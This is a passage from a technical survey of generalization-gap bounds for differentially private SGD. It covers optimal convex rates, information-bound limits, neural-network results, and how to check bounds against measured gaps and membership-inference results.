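|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.460 | 0.004 | 0.0017 |
| 30 | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |

From $z=1$ to $z=30$, the gap between training and population error falls to about a seventeenth of its size, while the population error triples and approaches 1/2. The gap in the linear loss stays the same. A training example's score exceeds a new example's by one unit, and the error gap shrinks because the noise becomes much larger than that unit. The population error rises because the noise also becomes much larger than the ten units of useful signal in the score.

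### The optimal rate for private convex learning

Bassily and colleagues chose the number of steps and the learning rate to balance these terms. For convex, Lipschitz and sufficiently smooth losses on a region of radius $R$, noisy SGD with $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-privacy reaches an excess population risk of at most

$$10\,RL\,\max\bigg(\frac1{\sqrt n},\ \frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\bigg).$$

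Up to the logarithm, this is the best possible rate, usually written $1/\sqrt n+\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$.

The $1/\sqrt n$ term comes from learning from a sample, and no algorithm, private or not, avoids it. Even the bias of a coin is uncertain by about $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ tosses. The other term comes from privacy. Replacing one example changes an average of $n$ gradients by up to $2L/n$, so hiding the change takes noise of order $L/(n\varepsilon)$ in every coordinate. The noise vector then has length about $\sqrt d\,L/(n\varepsilon)$, and a gradient error of that length can increase the loss by $R$ times that length.

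The proof sets $T$ to the smaller of $n/8$ and $\varepsilon^2n^2/(32\,d\log(1/\delta))$, with $\eta=R/(L\sqrt T)$. More steps reduce the term $R^2/(2\eta T)$, but they increase the stability bound and, at a fixed privacy budget, require more noise in each step. For $n=60{,}000$, $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=1/n^2$ and a few hundred weights, the proof's choice of $T$ gives 7,500 steps on batches of about 346, or 43 passes over the data, at a noise multiplier of about 6.6. The resulting bound on excess population risk is $0.041\,RL$.

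The privacy term in the bound becomes the larger one once $d\log(1/\delta)$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2n$, which happens here at about 2,700 weights. For a million weights the guarantee is $0.78\,RL$. This is of little use, because the untrained starting point at the centre of the region already has excess risk at most $RL$.

Stability was essential to reaching the rate. An analysis from 2014 had bounded the gap between population and training loss using the differential privacy guarantee itself. The gap is then of order $\varepsilon$ and the optimization error of order $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the gap but increases the optimization error. Their sum is smallest at $\varepsilon\approx d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$, which leaves an excess risk of the same order. With as many weights as examples, that is $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ using stability. At $n=60{,}000$,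 these are 0.064 and 0.004, ignoring constants.

Losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss, break the argument that gradient steps never stretch distances. Bassily and colleagues replace such a loss with its Moreau envelope,

$$\ell_M(w)=\min_v\Big(\ell(v)+\frac M2\lVert w-v\rVert^2\Big),$$

which is convex and $M$-smooth and lies at most $L^2/(2M)$ below the original. Training on the envelope reaches the same rate, although each step is more expensive because it has to solve a small minimization problem. They add that their bounds also hold with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

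### When the number of weights does not matter

The factor $d$ in the risk added by the noise comes from assuming that noise raises the loss equally in every direction. If we add Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ per coordinate to the weights, the expected loss rises by at most about $\tfrac12s^2$ times the trace of the Hessian, which is the curvature summed over all coordinate directions. For logistic regression on vectors of length at most 1, each example's loss has curvature only along its own input, and that curvature is at most $\tfrac14$, so the trace is at most $\tfrac14$ for any number of weights.

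In the running example with $\eta=1$, the noise accumulated over 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.17 per weight. Adding it to the final weights would raise the logistic loss by at most about 0.0035, whether the model has 784 weights or a million. The worst-case term $\frac{\eta d}2(zK/b)^2$ is 0.11 for 784 weights and 139 for a million.

Ma, Marinov and Zhang (2022), in *Dimension Independent Generalization of DP-SGD for Overparameterized Smooth Convex Optimization*, turn this observation into a theorem. They assume convex losses with bounded gradients and a bounded Hessian trace, and their version of DP-SGD also shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each step. Up to logarithms, the excess population risk is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for any $\varepsilon$ down to about $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.064 for 60,000 examples. The privacy term in their single-pass bound is proportional to

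$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)\,\mathrm{trace}(H)}{\varepsilon^2n},$$

where $H$ is an upper limit on the Hessian of the population loss, so $d$ matters only through the trace.

This does not contradict the lower bound of order $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$, which covers the hardest problems on a bounded region. Ma and colleagues do not constrain the weights and leave the constrained case open. The advantage also requires a small trace, so it disappears for the loss $\lVert w-Z\rVert^2$, where the trace is $2d$.

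### Where information bounds fall short

Uniform stability gives the optimal rate for convex problems. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, show that information bounds cannot do so in general. They prove a bound of $LR\sqrt{2I(W;S)/n}$ for Lipschitz losses on a bounded region, then construct convex problems on which it does not give the optimal rate.

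Each example in the construction is a long string of zeros and ones chosen by fair coin tosses. The dimension is so large, $\tfrac32n^2\cdot2^n$, that some coordinates are zero in every training example by chance. The loss penalizes a coordinate's weight when the example has a one there, and it contains a kink that pushes weights away from zero. After $2n^2$ steps of gradient descent, the penalty has kept the weights on ordinary coordinates near zero, while the weight on each all-zero coordinate has reached a clearly different value. The final weights therefore reveal which coordinates are zero in every training example.

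That list identifies the training set. It contains about $1.5n^2$ coordinates, and the probability that an example outside the training set is zero in all of them is negligible. The conditional mutual information is therefore of order $n$, close to its maximum, so the bound on the gap stays constant as $n$ grows, while the true gap falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not fix the bound. In so many dimensions, noise large enough to hide the list has a total length that changes the loss by a constant amount. Noise small enough to leave the loss almost unchanged, with variance of order $2^{-n}$ or less, hides almost nothing. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the sum of the information bound and the change in loss stays above a constant for every noise level, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. Individual-sample bounds and two kinds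 of PAC-Bayes bound fail in the same way. The problems are extreme, though, since the formula gives 629 million weights for only 20 examples.

Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, gives a result for every algorithm, including noisy ones. For any algorithm that reaches an excess population risk of $\epsilon<1/54$ with $n$ examples, there is a convex problem on which

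$$I(W;S)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i)\ \gtrsim\ \frac d{\epsilon^5n^6},$$

up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm that learns at the optimal rate $\epsilon\approx1/\sqrt n$ must then carry at least order $d/n^{3.5}$ nats. For 60,000 examples this exceeds one nat only when $d$ is above about $5\times10^{16}$, before counting the very small constant in the proof, so the theorem concerns the limit of ever more weights. For algorithms that nearly minimize the training loss, a finer analysis shows that the information bound can be no better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

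The proof uses an easy problem. The loss is $\lVert w-Z\rVert^2$, where each coordinate of $Z$ is $\pm1/\sqrt d$, drawn independently with some bias. The sample mean solves the problem with a gap of at most $2/n$ in any dimension.

Part of the failure comes from the constant in front of the information, however. Livni uses a bound for losses with a fixed range. For a fixed $w$ in the unit ball, the loss fluctuates only through $2w\cdot Z$, a sum of many small independent terms, and its sub-Gaussian constant is at most $2/\sqrt d$. The sample mean takes at most $n+1$ values per coordinate, so it carries at most $d\log(n+1)$ nats. Putting both into the bound of Xu and Raginsky makes the dimension cancel:

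$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot4}{d\,n}\cdot d\log(n+1)}=\sqrt{\frac{8\log(n+1)}n},$$

which is 0.038 for 60,000 examples. The lower bound on the information still holds, but in this example it does not force the gap bound to be vacuous. The cancellation relies on the independence of the coordinates.

These results leave every earlier information bound for DP-SGD valid. At noise multiplier $z$, the information per example is at most $1/(2z^2)$ nats in a single pass, even on the problems Haghifam and colleagues consider. But in $2^n$ dimensions the noise would overwhelm the gradients, and the model would be useless despite its small generalization gap. Livni makes the same point about Langevin dynamics, where the noise that keeps the information small in high dimensions also causes a large training error.

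The impossibility results do limit what an information bound can prove about a well-tuned run. Take the settings with which Bassily and colleagues reach the optimal rate. Substituting their noise into the earlier limit for Poisson subsampling gives a gap of at most about

$$\frac{\sigma\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}},$$

with $\sigma=RL$ for a Lipschitz loss measured relative to its value at the centre of the region. At $\varepsilon=1$ and 60,000 examples this is $0.075\,RL$, against $0.0014\,RL$ from stability. With 6 million examples the two limits are $0.063\,RL$ and $0.00014\,RL$. At a fixed privacy budget, the information limit hardly improves with more data, while the stability limit falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

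### Neural networks

Without convexity, gradient steps can stretch the distance between the two runs, and the same-noise argument gives a much weaker limit. Suppose each step in the running example, with $\eta=L=1$, stretches distances by a factor of up to 1.1. The push from the first batch can then grow by a factor of $1.1^{99}$, and the stability limit, averaged over the batches, rises from 0.0033 to 4.6. Noise does help in this setting. For the same stretch, the earlier argument, which uses later noise to hide a push instead of cancelling that noise between the runs, gave a limit of 0.022 on the 0–1 gap.

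Hardt and colleagues obtain a useful non-convex bound by decaying the learning rate. If the rate is at most $c/t$ at step $t$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the generalization gap for single-example updates is of order $T^{1-1/(Mc+1)}/n$. The proof uses the fact that SGD usually doesn't sample the replaced example until late in training, when the steps are too small for the resulting difference to grow much.

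*Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses full-batch training of two-layer networks that place a learnable one-variable function on each connection. It assumes that the network's gradients at initialization separate the two classes by a margin. Without privacy noise, the generalization gap is at most proportional to $\eta/n$ times the training loss summed over all steps, so a network that quickly fits its data also generalizes well. With noise, the population risk averaged over training is of order $\sqrt d/(n\varepsilon)$, up to logarithms and the margin, where $d$ is the number of input features, not the number of weights.

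Privacy adds a reason to limit width, because each extra hidden unit adds noisy coordinates. The guarantee therefore requires a width that grows only like a power of $\log n$, along with early stopping at $\eta T$ of order $n\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. In experiments on MNIST at $\varepsilon=2$, test accuracy peaked at about 8 hidden units and 64 steps and fell beyond that. The algorithm limits gradients by projecting the weights onto a ball instead of clipping.

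*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that noise can even raise the test accuracy of a two-layer convolutional network on synthetic data. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector whose sign gives the label, and the other contains only random noise. When the signal is weak, plain gradient descent fits the training set by memorizing the random patches, and its test error stays above 11%. Private gradient descent with early stopping can bring the test error below 1%.

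The noise helps because the activation function, a smoothed ReLU, is almost flat near zero. Under plain gradient descent, the filters respond so weakly to the signal that they barely learn it. Gradient noise pushes some filters past the flat part, and the signal they have learned then grows. The noise therefore helps by improving optimization, not by hiding the training examples.

In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and the strongest data noise, private training reached 95% test accuracy and plain training reached 75%. At the weakest data noise, both were close to 100%. Shi and colleagues chose the task to show that private training can reach higher test accuracy than plain training, and their analysis uses the full dataset at every step without clipping. They also cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues, in which private training needed a stronger signal than plain training.

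The opposite can happen when a server has to guard against faulty participants. In federated learning, some devices may send corrupted or malicious updates, and robust aggregation rules reduce their influence, for example by discarding the most unusual updates. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars et al., 2026) studies this setting when each device adds Gaussian noise to its own update before sending it.

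Giving both training runs the same noise no longer cancels it, because the aggregation rule's choice depends on the noisy updates. Suppose three devices send 0, 1 and 2.1, and the server averages the two closest together. It picks 0 and 1 and gets 0.5. If replacing one training example changes 2.1 to 1.9, the server picks 1 and 1.9 and gets 1.45. The 0.2 change in one update moves the result by 0.95, whereas it would move a plain average by about 0.07. When noise determines the spacing between updates, such jumps grow with the noise.

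For convex, smooth losses, Boudou and colleagues prove a stability limit of the form

$$2\eta L^2T\bigg(\frac1{hm}+\sqrt\kappa+\sqrt\kappa\,\frac sL\sqrt{1+\frac dh}\bigg),$$

up to constants. Here $h$ honest devices hold $m$ examples each, $s$ is the standard deviation of each device's noise per coordinate, and $\kappa$ measures how far the robust rule can stray from the honest average. With no faulty devices, $\kappa$ can be zero, and the noise-free limit of Hardt and colleagues returns. Otherwise the last term grows with the noise. A matching lower bound, for one particular robust rule, shows that this growth is real when privacy is weak.

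At strong privacy the effect reverses, so the gap first rises and then falls as the noise increases. Faulty devices can exploit the rule only if they can tell from the updates whether a particular example is in the training data. With enough noise they can't do this reliably, and adding more noise then reduces the gap, as it does in ordinary private training.

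## Checking a bound against a measured gap

One can usually measure the gap that a bound limits, but both the held-out error and the training error need some care.

### Measuring the gap

The training error has no sampling error, because the empirical risk is the average over the training examples. It must be computed with the final weights, in one evaluation over the whole training set without data augmentation or dropout. The running loss in a training log comes from earlier weights and can easily differ from the training error by more than the generalization gap.

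The held-out error only estimates the population error. With $m$ independent test examples and the 0–1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the two differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/0.05)}{2m}}.$$

For 10,000 test examples, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.014. The inequality has to hold at every error rate, so this margin is wider than necessary for accurate models. At a test error of 3%, the ordinary binomial margin is about 0.003.

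Even the smaller margin can be too coarse. In the running example, the bounds on the expected gap range from 0.05 down to 0.005, depending on the data order. A test set of 10,000 examples can show that the gap is well below 0.05, but measuring it to within 0.001 at a 3% error rate would take about 110,000 held-out examples. Averaging the gaps of ten models does not help much if they share a test set, since an unusually hard test set is hard for all of them.

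The measured gap has to use the same loss as the bound. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the two common measures, the accuracy gap and the loss gap, and finds that the loss gap gives smoother results across more than 1,000 models. This makes sense because accuracy changes only when an example crosses the decision boundary, while cross-entropy also reflects changes in confidence. If the bound uses cross-entropy capped at 4, the measured losses need the same cap, and the margin for 10,000 examples grows to 0.054.

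How the data is split also affects the measured gap. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri et al., 2026) recommends CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, for testing private training. CheXpert has 224,316 images from only 64,540 patients, so a random split by image would put many patients in both the training and test sets. If the model had memorized those patients, the measured gap would be misleadingly small, so the data should be split by patient.

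### When a held-out set is enough

If we only want a guarantee for one finished model, a test set gives one directly. If the model gets 3% of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, its population error is below 3.4% with 95% confidence. The best single-pass limit in the running example was 5.6% at a training error of 3%, and about 400 held-out examples with the same error rate would match it. Lampert and colleagues' limit for their private MNIST network was 24.8% at a training error of 16.4%, which about 150 test images would match. Anyone who can spare that many examples doesn't need the bound to certify the model.

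Some people have too little data to hold any out. If a phone with 50 examples holds out ten, the Hoeffding margin is 0.43, which is too wide to be useful. The per-step bound for a single pass at $z=10$ limits the expected gap to 0.1 and leaves all 50 examples for training. The held-out records may also be private, and publishing the exact test error reveals something about them. With 10,000 records, one person changes the error rate by at most 0.0001, so adding Laplace noise of scale 0.001 gives pure differential privacy with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

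A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Mokhtari and colleagues run a public leaderboard for private image classification, with shared datasets and fixed values of $\varepsilon$ (1, 3, 5 and 8). This makes results comparable, but many teams may choose their methods by their scores on the same images. If the teams had fixed 1,000 models in advance, the margin that covers all of them would rise only from 0.014 to 0.023. Choosing new models in response to earlier scores can increase the error far more, as in Smith's example of features that vote on random labels. If we take 1,000 random guessers, reverse those that score below 50%, and let them all vote, they score about 60% on a two-class test set of 10,000 examples.

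Differential privacy also helps here. Khatri (2017), in *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy*, points to the reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout from the same 2015 work as max-information. For each question, Thresholdout compares the answers on the training set and the holdout. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer plus noise. Only the disagreements use up much of the privacy budget, so the same holdout can serve for a very large number of questions as long as few of them overfit.

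The remaining reason to want a bound is to understand why a model generalizes, which measuring test error does not explain. Lampert and colleagues raise this objection to the common PAC-Bayes shortcut of training the prior on one part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. In deeper networks the posterior stays close to that prior, so the bound is effectively a held-out test of the prior and does not explain why the prior did not overfit.

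### Label noise, width and 27 networks

A bound can be much too large and still rise and fall with the true gap. Wang and colleagues tested whether theirs did, using training sets of 5,000 random examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST and small convolutional networks on the other two, using Langevin dynamics with recurring batches of 500. They minimized cross-entropy during training, but their bound was for the 0–1 loss.

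The first experiment changed the labels of 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training examples. Each network trained until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The measured gap and the computed bound both rose with the share of wrong labels, and their curves had similar shapes over the course of training.

The second experiment varied the width from 16 to 256 hidden units on MNIST and from 8 to 128 filters in the convolutional networks, with training runs of up to 400 epochs. Wider networks had smaller gaps despite having more parameters, and the bound also fell with width.

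For the third, Wang and colleagues trained 27 networks, one for each combination of three learning rates, three widths and three depths. They then used Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ to compare the ranking by bound with the ranking by measured gap. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 27 networks form 351 pairs, and $\tau=0.5$ means the rankings agree on about three quarters of them. The table includes a competing bound for Langevin dynamics that Negrea and others published in 2019.

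| Data and bound | Only learning rate varies | Only width varies | Only depth varies | All 27 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wang and colleagues | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| MNIST, 2019 bound | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

These correlations are respectable, but rank correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every bound by a thousand would leave the table unchanged. The width plots multiply the bound by 0.0007 for MNIST and SVHN and by 0.0009 for CIFAR-10. Where the plotted bound is 0.05, the actual bound is about 60 or 70, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

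The settings explain the size. In the label and width experiments, the noise on the averaged gradient had a standard deviation of only 0.002 at every learning rate. Putting this into the formula for recurring batches gives a limit of roughly

$$11\sqrt{\sum_{\text{epochs}}V_e},$$

where $V_e$ is the variance of a batch gradient in epoch $e$. For the limit to fall below 1 after 400 epochs, $V_e$ would have to average less than 0.00002.

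None of these runs used DP-SGD. They had no clipping, and their noise corresponds to a noise multiplier of about 1 at a clipping norm of 1 for hundreds of epochs. A DP-SGD run at those settings would have a limit of 10 from counting every use of the data over 400 epochs. The experiments are good evidence that gradient variance tracks the gap across these networks, but they provide none that the bound is close to the gap in size. They would also be hard to repeat with useful privacy, because a private network can't fit thousands of wrong labels.

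### A stress test with random labels

That inability to fit wrong labels provides an easy test of a DP-SGD bound. The test is to replace all the labels in a ten-class training set with labels drawn uniformly at random, then train with the same code and settings. Every model has a population error of exactly 0.9 on random labels, so the gap is 0.9 minus the training error, and the test needs no held-out data. In the running example, where the expected gap is at most 0.05, the training error must average at least 0.85. With 60,000 examples, chance moves the training error by only about 0.001.

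If the training error is 0.7, something is wrong. The code may be clipping the batch average instead of each example's gradient, the noise may be too small by a factor of the batch size, or the bound may come from a formula for a different data order. A training error of 0.89 doesn't prove the bound, since other data could produce a larger gap, but random labels come much closer to the worst case than ordinary photographs do.

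If some training labels are corrupted, the test labels need the same corruption so that both sets come from the same distribution. For example, if half the training labels are wrong and a model predicts every true label, its training error is 0.5 but its error on a clean test set is 0, which gives a meaningless gap of −0.5.

### Gaps of recent DP-SGD models

Recent measurements of the gap under DP-SGD come mostly from research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a fully connected network on Purchase100, a table of shopping records in 100 classes, and a convolutional network with about 770,000 weights on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training with DP-SGD and other remedies for overfitting, including a strong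 penalty on large weights.

| Data and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Measured gap | Limit on expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, ordinary | 97.76% | 87.54% | 0.102 | – |
| Purchase100, strong weight penalty | 77.76% | 76.16% | 0.016 | – |
| Purchase100, DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=2.38$ | 61.71% | 61.21% | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.97% | 87.91% | 0.121 | – |
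| CIFAR-10, strong weight penalty | 60.35% | 59.71% | 0.006 | – |
| CIFAR-10, DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=4.95$ | 59.51% | 59.55% | −0.0004 | 0.56 |

The last column is an estimate from $\varepsilon$. It assumes that $\delta=10^{-5}$, that $\varepsilon$ compares runs with and without one example, and that the privacy loss is close to that of a single Gaussian step, which is a reasonable approximation after many noisy steps. The two private runs are then about as private as single steps with noise multipliers $z$ of 1.7 and 0.9, and the limit is $\sigma/z$ with $\sigma=\tfrac12$.

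On Purchase100 the bound is almost sixty times the measured gap. On CIFAR-10, with the standard test set of 10,000 images, the measured gap is uncertain by about 0.01 in either direction, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Lampert and colleagues certify much tighter bounds on CIFAR-10, but for far less accurate networks.

Privacy alone does not explain the small gaps. The CIFAR-10 network with the strong weight penalty has no privacy guarantee, yet its accuracy and gap are nearly the same as the private network's. Both networks fit their training data badly, which limits how much they can overfit. On Purchase100, the weight penalty gave a gap of only 0.016 and a test accuracy 15 points higher than DP-SGD's.

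### What membership attacks add

Attack results give a second estimate of the gap. If an attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an example correctly, the attack's true positive rate is the training accuracy and its false positive rate is the test accuracy. The difference between these rates, called the attacker's advantage, equals the accuracy gap. The attack's AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, is one half plus half the gap.

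An accuracy gap of 0.12 guarantees that the best membership-inference attack has an AUC of at least 0.56. Khalil and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60 on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.50 on their private one.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) ran four attacks on a larger CIFAR-10 network, trained with DP-SGD on 30,000 images. The attack AUC on the baseline model was between 0.48 and 0.50 for every $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 8. If those attacks are at least as strong as the simple one above, the accuracy gap is at most about 0.01 even at $\varepsilon=8$, where privacy-based bounds are close to vacuous.

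A small gap does not imply good privacy, however. In the comparison of more than 1,000 models mentioned earlier, attack success varied up to tenfold among models with the same gap. The gap is an average over all examples, and an attacker may need only a few unusual ones. Khalil and colleagues found that the most exposed examples in a well-generalizing network tend to be outliers in their class, such as a photo of a cat behind a red net.

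### A gap that does not respond to noise

*LLM-CEG* (2026) compares the average loss on training texts with the average loss on other texts for four language models, one trained without differential privacy and three trained with it.

| $\varepsilon$ | Noise multiplier | Training loss after 10 epochs | Measured loss gap | Limit, loss capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.15 | 0.2995 | – |
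| 8 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.0330 | 23 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.79 | 0.0328 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.91 | 6.08 | 0.0321 | 4.0 |

Losses and gaps are in nats. The bounds assume that each example is used ten times and that the loss lies between 0 and 10, which gives $\sigma=5$. Two of the three bounds exceed the range of the loss.

The measured gap barely changes while the noise multiplier rises more than fivefold and the training loss rises from 1 to 6. The paper's explanation is that privacy at any of these levels pushes memorization below what the attack can detect. That may be right, but I would then expect a gap nearer zero. I suspect that the remaining 0.03 comes at least partly from a difference between the two sets of texts, with the held-out ones slightly harder for any model. Evaluating the starting weights on both sets is an easy way to check. Those weights do not depend on either set, so any gap they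 show comes from the texts and can be subtracted, though only approximately, since the same texts may be more or less difficult for a trained model.

### Warning signs

An invalid bound can easily pass this comparison, because valid bounds are often much larger than measured gaps. A bound of 0.03 for the private Purchase100 network would look excellent beside the measured gap of 0.005, even if the formula behind it gave values ten times too small. The formula and its inputs therefore need checking separately.

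| Warning sign | Usual cause | Section that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit exceeds the range of the loss, such as 1.2 for an error rate | Too little noise for the number of times training uses each example | A bound from the privacy parameters alone |
| The limit stays the same when someone scrambles the labels | The formula uses the clipping norm, the worst case, instead of the measured gradient variance | A bound from the noise in each step: Gaussian and Laplace |
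| The limit ignores the learning rate | The learning rate multiplies gradient and noise alike and cancels; stability bounds keep it | Stability, and what the noise costs in population risk |
| $\sigma$ comes from a loss that nobody capped | Raw cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it has no range from which to take $\sigma$ | Step one: which assumption the loss satisfies |
| The limit is the same after one epoch and after twenty | A single-pass formula applied to repeated use of the data | Which data order each bound allows |
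| A contraction factor such as 0.9 appears without a calculation from $D$, $\eta$, $K$ and the noise | Someone assumed the factor; at usual DP-SGD settings it is practically 1 | How later noise erases early examples |
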